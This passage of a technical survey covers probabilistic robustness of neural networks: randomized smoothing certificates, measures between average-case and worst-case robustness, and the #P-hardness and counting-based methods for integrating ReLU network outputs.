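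The theorem assumes nothing about the network. If the distance is increased from 0.23 to 0.5, at least Φ(−2.33 + 5), or 99.6%, of noisy images have an error within that distance. Both distances are much smaller than the noise itself. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers per image, so noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves an image by 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54. When 1% of noisy images are errors, most noisy images are within a twentieth of that distance of an error.

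This result describes noisy images, and in general it does not give the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A linear classifier is an exception, because the distance from the clean image to the boundary is then exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ). But suppose a network errs only on inputs more than 5.71 away from the clean image. About 1% of noisy images are that far out, so μ is 1%, and half of the noisy images are within about 0.17 of an error, even though the clean image has no error within 5.71. An error can also lie right beside the clean image but occupy so little volume that noise almost never hits it.

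How real networks behave therefore has to be measured. Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss. When the search started from noisy images, five models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were already close to the theoretical limit. From clean images, most of the distances they found were near the prediction for a linear classifier. An adversarially trained model deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

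The prediction can be far off for individual images. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet model classified 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The linear prediction for the distance to the nearest image classified as a poodle is 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189, which is a good match. But an attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at a distance of 0.024.

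One known exception is a model adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It resisted small changes to its input but was less accurate in noise than an ordinary model (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). Earlier research had found that this model learned to round input pixels to light or dark.

In practice, the theorem is useful for refuting claims of robustness. If a classifier's typical noisy image at σ = 0.1 is more than 0.5 away from any error, its error rate in that noise must be below Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A few thousand random draws can often show that the error rate is higher than that. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken and found that none of them reduced errors in Gaussian noise, so this quick test would have been a warning. It could not have certified a defence that passed, because the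 theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance to an error.

Later theorems do not depend on an observed error rate. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives limits that apply even to classifiers with no ordinary test errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to show that convolutional networks, a common design for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Random weights are very different from trained ones, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about any deployed network.

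### Averaging a classifier to obtain a guarantee

The same geometry can also prove robustness, at the price of changing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give when one adds Gaussian noise to x. Let A be that class and let p be its probability, with p above one half. Then g returns A at every input closer to x than

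σΦ⁻¹(p).

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy inputs moves along with it, and the probability that f returns A may fall. All one knows about f is the value of p, so one has to ask how far the probability could fall for the worst possible f. That f would return A on a set that has probability p under the original cloud and as little as possible under the shifted one. The ratio of the shifted density to the original density rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore spends its probability p where the ratio is lowest, which is everything on the near side of a plane at right angles to δ. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical tests.)

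That plane lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x. After the shift, the centre of the cloud is closer to the plane by the length of δ, and the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is that length. It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the guarantee reaches a distance of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone supports no larger radius, because for any bigger shift some classifier with the same p would make g change its answer.

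If f errs on a share μ of noisy inputs, then p = 1 − μ and the radius is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as in the isoperimetric theorem. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.23. A typical noisy input is then at most 0.23 from an error of f, and the clean input is at least 0.23 from any input where g's answer changes.

Smoothing avoids the problem in the cube argument because the noise limits the slope. Work after the original theorem showed that if h(x) is the smoothed probability of a class, then Φ⁻¹(h(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for every network and any number of inputs. Cohen and colleagues describe limits on the slope of the network itself as very loose for expressive networks.

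The pointwise guarantee applies only to g. Suppose the input is a single number x₀, the noise has σ = 0.1, and f is wrong only within 0.001 of x₀. The noisy input lands in that interval about 0.8% of the time, so p is 99.2% and g is provably right everywhere within 0.24 of x₀, even though f is wrong at x₀ itself. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which means running the network many times for each input.

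The smoothed classifier is also less accurate. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported the share of images that g both classified correctly and could certify at a given radius:

| Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

A radius of 1.0 allows 1,000 pixels to each change by 8 brightness levels out of 255, or one pixel to change from black to white. These are small perturbations for a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time.

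The theorem requires p or a lower limit on it, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. In practice, one uses Monte Carlo sampling to get a lower limit that holds with a chosen confidence, so a certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all return class A, p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would extend it only to 4.3σ. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

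Recent work mostly tries to reduce this computation or extend the theorem. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the smoothed class probabilities directly, then uses held-out examples to calibrate a safety margin. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that take less computation, with marginal guarantees, which hold for a stated proportion of inputs but may fail for any particular one. That seems a real concession, since the purpose of smoothing was to get from a proportion to a statement about each input.

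Two other papers relax the conditions on the noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that σ may differ from input to input as long as it stays constant within each certified region, so a system can use little noise where it needs accuracy and more where it needs a large radius. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the Neyman–Pearson step to inputs that mix continuous and discrete parts. A harder problem is that f must classify noisy inputs well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that this usually means training f on noise, so a theorem that covers every network still certifies little for one trained without noise.

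For quantitative properties, the formula is useful even without a smoothed classifier. Suppose f violates its requirement with probability 10⁻⁶ under Gaussian noise centred on x. If the centre moves by a distance of σ, the violation probability rises to at most Φ(−4.75 + 1), or about 9 × 10⁻⁵. This bound is proved for f itself and does not weaken as the number of input variables grows. The general method for handling a wrong distribution, which multiplies the violation probability by the largest ratio between the two densities, gives no bound here because the ratio of two shifted Gaussians is unbounded.

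### Measures between the average and the worst case

Instead of converting one extreme into the other, one can measure something in between. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), use the L^q norm of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse:

(E[loss^q])^(1/q),

where the average runs over random perturbations of one input. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and the norm approaches the worst case. They estimated it for CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged over the test images. The table puts their results beside exact values for the example network.

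| | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(10x − 9) | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | at least 18.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | at least 1.4 |

The ordinary network is better on average but worse at q = 10. Reporting only the average and the worst case would show that the ranking changes, but not that it has already changed by q = 10.

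Plain random sampling fails for large q because perturbations with a high loss dominate the integral and random draws rarely hit them. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, random sampling gave an estimate of 1.22 from 500 draws. Rice and colleagues got 4.99 with the same number of steps using path sampling. This method draws perturbations with probability proportional to loss^t, raises t gradually from 0 to q so that the draws move towards high losses, and takes the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

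Even an exact norm can be far below the worst-case loss in high dimension. A bad region that fills a share v of the perturbations contributes only its loss times v^(1/q). The cube argument allows v to be as small as (m/L)^d, so with m/L = 0.02, 3,072 inputs and q = 1,000, the contribution could be less than 1/100,000 of the loss. The norm reliably reveals such a region only if q is large compared with the number of inputs. A proved upper limit on the norm would still tightly bound the proportion of violations. For example, if the norm at q = 100 were proved to be at most half the limit c, Markov's inequality for powers would put that proportion at or below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Path sampling estimates the norm but does not prove an upper limit on it.

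Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ignore a fixed share ρ of the perturbations instead. Their measure is the smallest number u that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of perturbations. For the example network it is 0.8 at ρ = 2% and 0.5 at ρ = 5%. This quantity is awkward to train on, so they minimise the average of the worst share ρ, known in finance as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is never smaller than u, and one can write it as the minimum over α of

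α + E[max(0, loss − α)]/ρ.

For the example network at ρ = 2%, the minimum is at α = 0.8 and equals 0.8 + 0.002/0.02 = 0.9, which is the mean of the top 2% of outputs. This tail mean can therefore be computed using ordinary averages and a search over the single number α.

Robey and colleagues proved that this kind of robustness can require almost no loss of accuracy. For two classes with Gaussian data and a linear classifier, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any ρ above 0, but does not vanish as d grows when ρ = 0. They present this as relief from an over-cautious requirement, but the same geometry makes the requirement weak in high dimensions. In a ball of radius ε with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to any plane through the centre, so a plane 0.042ε from the centre has 99% of the ball on one side. A linear classifier can therefore be robust to 99% of perturbations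 even though an attacker needs only about 4% of the allowed distance to defeat it.

Their experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with their method had 93.8% accuracy on clean images, and 88.6% of images counted as robust to at least 99% of random perturbations. The best adversarially trained network reached 82.9% on the same robustness measure. (They report a lead of more than six points, but their figures give 5.65.) Under a PGD attack, however, their network's accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 50.0% for the adversarially trained network.

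Another objection to the tolerance, raised in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), is that no finite sample can verify that a failure probability is below ρ, so the practical guarantee becomes a probability about a probability. This is true, but it also applies to smoothing certificates, and a confidence bound is a reasonable answer in both cases. A more serious objection is that the perturbation distribution is assumed to be known. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) replaces the known distribution with a conservative one learned from data. *A statistical measure for comparing the robustness of neural networks* needs no such distribution because it allows exceptions only among images. It reports the largest perturbation size at which no more than a chosen share of images fail a worst-case check.

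Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) disagree with Robey and colleagues about how to train networks. In *PRBench*, the largest comparison so far, they evaluated 229 models on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training usually gives the best robustness to random perturbations as well as to attacks, and that training on random perturbations does not give robustness to attacks. Part of the disagreement arises because they count only images that the network classifies correctly before any perturbation, while the earlier code, they report, also included the others. The third column of figures below multiplies their figures by clean accuracy to give the share of all test images. All rows are for one network design on CIFAR-10.

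| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust to 99% of noise, share of correctly classified images | Same, share of all images | Accuracy under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% |

Adversarial training is clearly best when the share is taken over correctly classified images, but it comes last, and plain random noise comes first, when the share is taken over all images. The share of all images seems more relevant for a deployed system that has to give some answer on every image. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to train against random perturbations, but the recalculated column is evidence against that at small noise levels. The case for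 adversarial training is stronger at four times the noise range, where the adversarially trained network still gave the right answer on 94.9% of perturbations, compared with 47.1% for the ordinary one. These percentages again count only images that each network had classified correctly.

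## How hard the integral is to compute

The average output of ReLU(10x − 9) took one line to work out, but a network with many inputs and layers can have too many linear pieces to list. Deciding whether such a network has even one violation is hard in the worst case. Counting the violations and integrating the output exactly are both harder.

### Finding one violation and counting all of them

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and they call this polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. Whether a network has a violation in a region is one of these questions, because a violating input is a proof that can be checked by running the network once. A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and is at least as hard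 as everything else in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete question would give one for every question in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching problems of counting such proofs. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a count above zero means "yes", and it can be much harder. For example, a logical formula made of alternatives joined by "or" is easy to satisfy, because one consistent alternative is enough. But counting all the ways to satisfy it is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in #P.

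Earlier research had shown that finding one violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, and Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violations is #P-complete. Both proofs start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes every clause in the formula true. Each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or".

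A network can encode a formula by representing true as 1 and false as 0. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its terms, so it equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of the clauses. If a violation means an output equal to the number of clauses, the violations are exactly the satisfying assignments, so the two counts are equal.

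Take the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b), which is true when exactly one of the variables is true. The network is

2 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1).

The network outputs 1, 2, 2 and 1 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it has two violations, and the formula has two satisfying assignments.

This argument relies on inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. If a and b can take any value from 0 to 1, the output is 2 along the line a + b = 1, including at (0.5, 0.5), and that line has no area. The theorem is therefore about counting inputs on a grid, and integrals over a continuous region need a further argument.

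The gap also appears in practice. For three of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, a verifier took about 8 seconds each to find a violation. The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues keeps halving the region until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and it had not finished on any of these three after 24 hours. (It relied on a different verifier, so the comparison is rough.)

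#P-completeness concerns exact counts, and approximate ones can be much easier. Random sampling usually gets within one percentage point of a violation proportion with 10,000 draws, however many inputs the network has. Getting within, say, a factor of two is harder, because a method that can do this can also tell a proportion of zero from a tiny positive one, and so can decide whether any violation exists. But it is not much harder than that. Given a solver for NP questions, a randomised algorithm can approximate a count to within any constant factor using polynomially many calls to the solver.

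### Which logics can express an integral

The two kinds of question also differ in the language one needs to state them. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, compare two logics. The first is first-order logic over the real numbers. Its formulas use addition, multiplication, comparison, the usual connectives, and the quantifiers "for every real number" and "there is a real number". A symbol F stands for the function that the network computes. Robustness around a point a is then one line:

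for every x, if d(x, a) < ε then |F(x) − F(a)| < δ,

where d is a distance. The same logic can express a derivative, or the smallest change to a loan application that would get it approved.

First-order logic over the reals cannot express that F integrates to zero between 0 and 1, even for networks with a single input. To prove this, Grohe and colleagues take two finite sets of points in the interval. They construct a function that is zero except for narrow triangular spikes of equal size, pointing up at each point in the first set and down at each point in the second. The function is continuous and piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can compute it. Its integral is zero exactly when the two sets have equally many points. A formula for the integral condition could therefore be used to test whether two finite sets are the same size, which a known theorem shows is impossible in this logic.

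The second logic, FO(SUM), treats the network as a graph of neurons with weights. Its variables range over neurons instead of real numbers, and its expressions can include arithmetic on weights and sums over sets of neurons, much as an SQL query can total a column. For each fixed depth and number of inputs, a single FO(SUM) expression gives the integral over any box for every such network.

With one input and one hidden layer, the calculation is short. A hidden neuron ReLU(wx + b) can bend the graph only at x = −b/w. One evaluates the network at each of these breakpoints and at the ends of the interval, and puts the points in order. Between neighbouring points x₁ and x₂, with outputs y₁ and y₂, the graph is straight and the area is

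½(y₁ + y₂)(x₂ − x₁).

The sum of these areas is the integral. Several neurons may bend the graph at the same place, so the FO(SUM) expression divides by the number of duplicates.

For example, the network ReLU(1000x − 980) − ReLU(1000x − 981) is the steep approximation to the violation function of ReLU(10x − 9) with a limit of 0.8. It has breakpoints at x = 0.98, where its output is 0, and x = 0.981, where its output is 1. The areas under its three linear pieces are 0, 0.0005 and 0.019, which add up to 0.0195, the 1.95% found earlier.

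With more inputs, the pieces are polytopes, and the proof has to cut the input space into cells along all the planes where the function bends. Exact integration still takes polynomial time when the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, because Grohe (2026) shows in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can evaluate any fixed FO(SUM) expression. But the expression changes with both the depth and the number of inputs, so the degree of the polynomial could be very high for a network like ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and six hidden layers.

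If the depth can grow, the guarantee no longer applies, even for networks with a single input. Grohe notes that deciding whether the integral from 0 to 1 is nonzero is then NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* that earlier hardness proofs for verification relied on a growing number of inputs. Without a depth limit, FO(SUM) cannot even express whether F(0) = 0, because each of its expressions can follow the network only for a limited distance, and one can always insert a longer chain of neurons that pass a value along unchanged.

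### A Boolean formula inside an integral

The 3-SAT network above failed on continuous inputs because values like 0.5 could count as partly true. *Computational Math with Neural Networks Is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) fixes this with a ramp that is 0 up to t = ½, rises linearly to 1 at t = 1 − η, and stays at 1. The rise is steep because η is slightly below ½. Two ReLU neurons can compute the ramp. The network uses three hidden layers to apply the ramp first to every variable or negated variable, then to the sum within every clause, and finally to 1 minus the total shortfall of the clauses.

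If no assignment satisfies the formula, rounding each coordinate of any input in the n-dimensional cube to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. Every term in that clause was at most ½ at the original input, so the ramps turn all of them into 0 and the final output is 0. The network is then zero everywhere on the cube. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 1 at every input within η of it in each coordinate. These inputs fill a cube of volume ηⁿ, slightly less than 2⁻ⁿ. The integral is therefore zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

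The same integral also gives the number of satisfying assignments. The output equals the formula's truth value at the nearest corner of the cube, except where some coordinate lies between η and 1 − η. This region fills at most a fraction n(1 − 2η) of the cube, so 2ⁿ times the integral differs from the number of satisfying assignments by at most 2ⁿ·n(1 − 2η). If η is close enough to ½ to make this bound less than ½, rounding gives the exact count. The weights become large, but each takes only a little more than n bits to write down. Integrating networks with three hidden layers exactly is therefore at least as hard as any problem in #P, for continuous inputs as well as for grids.

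To get a sharper result about how fast the error of an approximate method can shrink, Feischl and colleagues assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). Checking satisfiability by trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, for any base below 2, such as 1.99, there is a clause length for which no algorithm can always finish in 1.99ⁿ steps.

Now suppose that an integration method has an error of about N^(−γ) after N steps, measured relative to the root mean square of the output. For an output between 0 and 1 with integral I, the root mean square is at most √I. To tell an integral of 2⁻ⁿ from zero, the method needs N^(−γ) to be below roughly 2^(−n/2), which takes

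N = 2^(n/(2γ))

steps. Monte Carlo sampling has γ = ½ and needs about 2ⁿ steps, no better than trying every assignment. A method with γ = 1 would settle a formula with 50 variables in about 2²⁵ steps, or 34 million, instead of 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵. Under SETH that is impossible in general. No method could then guarantee a rate better than Monte Carlo's for all networks with three hidden layers, even if it could read every weight.

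The networks in this theorem grow with the budget, since their width and number of inputs are proportional to log N. A second version fixes the number of inputs, which can be as low as one, and lets the depth grow instead. It uses a function that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0. Applying this function repeatedly to a starting number gives a sequence of values. For every string of zeros and ones, there is an interval of starting numbers whose sequences stay close to that string, so one input can replace n variables.

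With two hidden layers, Feischl and colleagues can still make the integral exactly zero for unsatisfiable formulas, but the cube around a satisfying assignment is much smaller, so the limit on γ is weak. With one hidden layer, the integral is easy to compute. Each neuron depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, so its integral over a cube reduces to a one-dimensional integral that standard numerical methods compute accurately.

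### The hypothesis turns out to be false

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a weaker assumption which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. SETH implies the weaker hypothesis, so it is false too. The refutation included a theorem about counting, which Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2026), in *Fast Quadrature of Neural Networks via #SAT*, put to use a month later. If the clauses have bounded length and their number is at most proportional to the number of variables n, a computer can count the satisfying assignments in roughly

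2^(C·n/√(log n))

steps, where C is a constant.

The limit on integration methods was a conditional theorem, and its condition is false. The proof is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to think Monte Carlo's rate is the best possible. The 2025 paper derived similar limits for solving a differential equation and for multiplying by a matrix that a network encodes, and these lose their support in the same way.

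A fast algorithm for satisfiability handles the networks that encode formulas. The theorem covers every network of the given size, and most of these do not come from a formula, so the algorithm does not show that a faster method exists for all of them.

### Integration by counting assignments

In 2025 the three authors converted formulas into integrals. Their 2026 paper does the reverse, converting a network's integral into a formula so that any program that counts satisfying assignments can compute the integral.

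Averaging a network's outputs over a grid of points approximates its integral. Each input runs from 0 to 1. Dividing this range into 2^m equal cells and taking their midpoints gives 2^(md) grid points for d inputs. For ReLU(10x − 9) and m = 4, the midpoints are 1/32, 3/32 and so on up to 31/32. Only the last two give positive outputs, 2/32 and 22/32, so the average over all 16 points is 0.0469, compared with the true integral of 0.05.

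Listing the grid points is practical for one input but not for twenty. The formula avoids listing them by representing a grid point as md true-or-false variables, the binary digits of its position. If all the weights are fractions, the output at every grid point is a whole number U divided by a common denominator, which is 32 in the example. A logical circuit can compute U exactly from the digits, using binary addition and multiplication.

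A formula can only be true or false at a grid point, so it needs some way to represent the size of U. Feischl and colleagues add further variables, the threshold bits, which spell out a whole number t, and they require t < U. At a grid point with U = 22, the thresholds 0 to 21 all meet this requirement, which gives 22 satisfying assignments. The point with U = 2 gives two more, and the others give none. The formula has 24 satisfying assignments in all, and

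24 / (16 × 32) = 0.0469

is the grid average. If outputs can be negative, the circuit first adds a constant to U, and one subtracts its contribution at the end.

The last step rewrites the circuit as a 3-SAT formula by adding one variable for every logic gate. The grid position and the threshold determine the values of these variables, so the number of satisfying assignments stays the same. The formula's size grows only polynomially with the network's size and with m, although the grid grows exponentially. A computer-checked proof covers the case of one input.

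The grid average differs from the true integral by at most

(K/4)·2^(−2m).

K is the product of one number from each layer, the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one neuron in that layer. The example network has K = 10, so at m = 4 the bound is 0.0098. The actual error is 0.0031.

The proof bounds the error along one input at a time. The midpoint rule is exact wherever the graph is straight, so errors arise only in cells where it bends. A bend that changes the slope by Δ in a cell of width h causes an error of at most Δh²/8. The weights limit the total change of slope along each input, and adding the errors over all inputs gives the bound. Each extra binary digit per input in the grid divides the bound by four. K can be very large in a deep network, but K = 10¹⁰ requires only about 15 more digits per input than K = 10 for the same error bound.

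Computing a violation proportion requires a finer grid because the 0/1 violation function jumps. The steep approximation that gave 1.95% has K = 2,000 instead of 10, so keeping the error bound below 0.0098 takes eight binary digits instead of four.

### A faster rate for a fixed network

Combined with the new counting theorem, this translation gives a convergence rate. For any fixed network and a large enough budget of N steps, the error is at most

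N^(−c·√(log₂ log₂ N)),

where c depends on the network. Monte Carlo's exponent stays at −½, whereas this one grows without limit, so the method eventually beats every fixed power of N.

The guaranteed exponent can match Monte Carlo's ½ only at an extremely large N. The constant c is 1/(16C₀(1 + d + Pp)), where P counts the nonzero weights and the biases, p is the number of binary digits per weight, and C₀ is an unspecified constant of at least 1. For ReLU(10x − 9), a network with one hidden neuron, P and p are both 4, so c is at most 1/288. The guaranteed exponent then reaches ½ only when log₂ log₂ N is at least 144², or 20,736, which means N is at least 2 to the power 2^20,736. The guarantee therefore has no practical value, though the method may do much better than it guarantees.

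A more basic objection is that integrating a fixed ReLU network piece by piece gives the exact answer after some finite time, and zero error beats any rate. That time may be extremely long, but the new theorem's starting point can also depend on the network. Feischl and colleagues note that their constants can be the same for all networks with a given number of inputs, width, depth and finite set of permitted weights. But there are only finitely many such networks, so the objection still applies.

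The new method does not give a better rate for networks that grow with the budget, like those in the 2025 theorem, though such a rate would be more useful. For those networks, the number of weights and the number of grid digits are both proportional to log N, so the formula has on the order of (log N)² variables. This makes the bound on the counting time far larger than N.

The translation is more valuable than the rate. It works with any counting program, so integration gets faster whenever counting does. Given an exact counter, one can compute the integral to m binary digits in time polynomial in m and the network's size, so high-precision integration is about as hard as counting satisfying assignments, and no harder.

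### Experiments with narrow bumps

Feischl and colleagues compared their method with Monte Carlo on networks whose output is zero except in a tiny part of the cube. The "corner bump" is ReLU(½ − Σxᵢ), which is positive only where all the inputs are close to 0. The "centred bump" is ReLU(¼ − Σ|xᵢ − ½|), which is positive only near the middle. For each network, the table shows the most precise counting run beside the Monte Carlo runs with the closest running times. Errors are relative to the true integral.

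| Network | Counting: time | Counting: error | Monte Carlo: time | Monte Carlo: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner bump, 8 inputs | 3.87 s | 1.52% | 5.13 s | 47.6% |
| Corner bump, 12 inputs | 6.11 s | 23.7% | 7.52 s | 100% |
| Centred bump, 8 inputs | 5.41 s | 46% | 6.01 s | 24.3% |

The first row is impressive. The grid had 2⁹⁶ points, and the program took their average in under four seconds.

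With 12 inputs, all eleven Monte Carlo runs returned zero because their samples missed the bump. Each run used 2²⁷ samples, about 134 million, but the bump fills only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the cube, so a run has less than a 0.01% chance of hitting it even once.

With 8 inputs, the two bumps have the same volume, about one ten-millionth of the cube, and a run should hit each about 13 times. The standard error formula predicts a relative error of 37% for both, so the measured errors of 47.6% and 24.3% probably differ by chance, because each comes from a small set of runs. Monte Carlo was more accurate on the centred bump, but a fairer comparison would use its predicted error of 37%, against 46% for the other method.

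Counting did so much worse on the centred bump because the program rounded every output down to a multiple of 1/32, compared with 1/256 for the 8-input corner bump. The average output inside the centred bump is only 1/36, so rounding down loses almost half the integral. The centred bump needs 17 hidden neurons and the corner bump needs one, and the larger formula presumably left less time for precision. That is a bad sign for realistic networks, since one ACAS Xu network has 300.

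The corner bumps are also networks with one hidden layer, which Feischl and colleagues had already shown to be easy to integrate. With 8 inputs, the integral is (½)⁹/9!, or about 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. The experiment shows that counting can find a tiny bump that random draws mostly miss, but counting was not necessary here, because the integral can be computed by hand.

The experiments also did not test the new theory. They used GANAK, an existing counting program, instead of the algorithm from the refutation. They also evaluated the network at the left end of each cell instead of the midpoint, so the error bound above does not apply to them.

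### Limits that do not depend on the hypothesis

The refutation does not affect the NP-completeness and #P-completeness results, because the new algorithms are faster than exponential time but still far slower than polynomial time. A fully connected ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. With ten binary digits for each weight and each input, the size estimate of Feischl and colleagues gives a formula with about 16 million variables. Even if the constant C in the counting time were 1, the guaranteed time would be about 2 to the power 3 million. Practical counting programs often run much faster than their worst-case guarantees, but nobody can rely on this for an untried network.

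Another limit applies to methods that use only a network's outputs on chosen inputs. Earlier research cited by Feischl and colleagues ruled out higher-order rates for such methods on neural networks in general. That result does not depend on an assumption about satisfiability, because a finite set of test inputs can always miss a narrow bump in the network's output. A method that improves on sampling for every network therefore has to use the weights.

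## Exact values and proved bounds for small networks

Some methods use a network's weights to compute an average output or a violation proportion exactly, or to prove that it lies between two limits. One such method turns the integral into a counting problem, but others work directly on the input region and have handled larger networks. The hardness results apply to all of these methods, so each becomes impractically slow at some network size. The number of inputs usually affects their speed more than the number of neurons does.

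### Adding up the linear pieces

The area formula for networks with one input extends to simplices, the shapes with one more corner than the space has dimensions (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in three dimensions). If a function is linear on a simplex, its integral there is the simplex's volume times the average of the function's values at the corners. To integrate a ReLU network under a uniform distribution, one finds its linear pieces, cuts them into simplices and adds up the integrals.

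The network ReLU(x + y − 1) on the unit square outputs 0 below the diagonal x + y = 1. The region above the diagonal is a triangle of area ½. The output is linear there, with values 0, 0 and 1 at the corners, so it averages ⅓ over the triangle and ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 over the square. The line x + y = 1.5 cuts off the part of the triangle where the output exceeds 0.5. That part has area ⅛, so the violation proportion for a limit of 0.5 is 12.5%.

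Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, extended this calculation to any input density that is polynomial or piecewise polynomial on a box. They cut each linear piece along the surface where the output equals a chosen value, divide what remains into simplices and integrate the density over each one. In the example, the density 4xy gives more weight to inputs near the corner where both are 1, which raises the violation proportion from 12.5% to 34.4%. The paper demonstrates the method on a small iris flower classifier with two inputs and 12 neurons, recovering the exact distribution of one of its scores.

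For other densities, such as a Gaussian truncated to a box, they bound the density above and below with piecewise polynomials. They bound smooth activation functions similarly, with straight segments above and below the curve. This gives proved lower and upper bounds instead of an exact value, and finer pieces tighten the bounds. In their experiments, some Monte Carlo estimates fell outside the bounds even with large samples, so in those cases the bounds were narrower than the sampling error.

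This method becomes impractical when there are too many pieces. With d inputs, L layers and at most w neurons per layer, the number of pieces can grow like w^(dL). That is 10,000 for a network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, and about 10⁵¹ for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Trained networks may have far fewer pieces than the formula allows, but even small networks can take a long time to analyze. In *PREMAP*, Zhang and colleagues ran an exact method based on linear pieces on the parking-lot network, which has 20 hidden neurons, and it took about 53 minutes on average to find the inputs assigned to one lot.

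Networks with one hidden layer avoid this problem, since one can integrate each neuron separately. Baharlouei and colleagues do this on polygons. Their algorithm finds the part of the polygon where a neuron is active by keeping the corners where it is active and adding a new corner wherever an edge crosses the line at which it switches off. It then cuts the resulting polygon into triangles. Computing the average output of a network with n neurons takes n such polygons. The differential equations that Baharlouei and colleagues wanted to solve also involve products of neurons, which need a polygon for every pair, so the number of polygons grows with n². Integrating neurons separately doesn't work for violation proportions, since whether the output exceeds a limit depends on all the neurons together.

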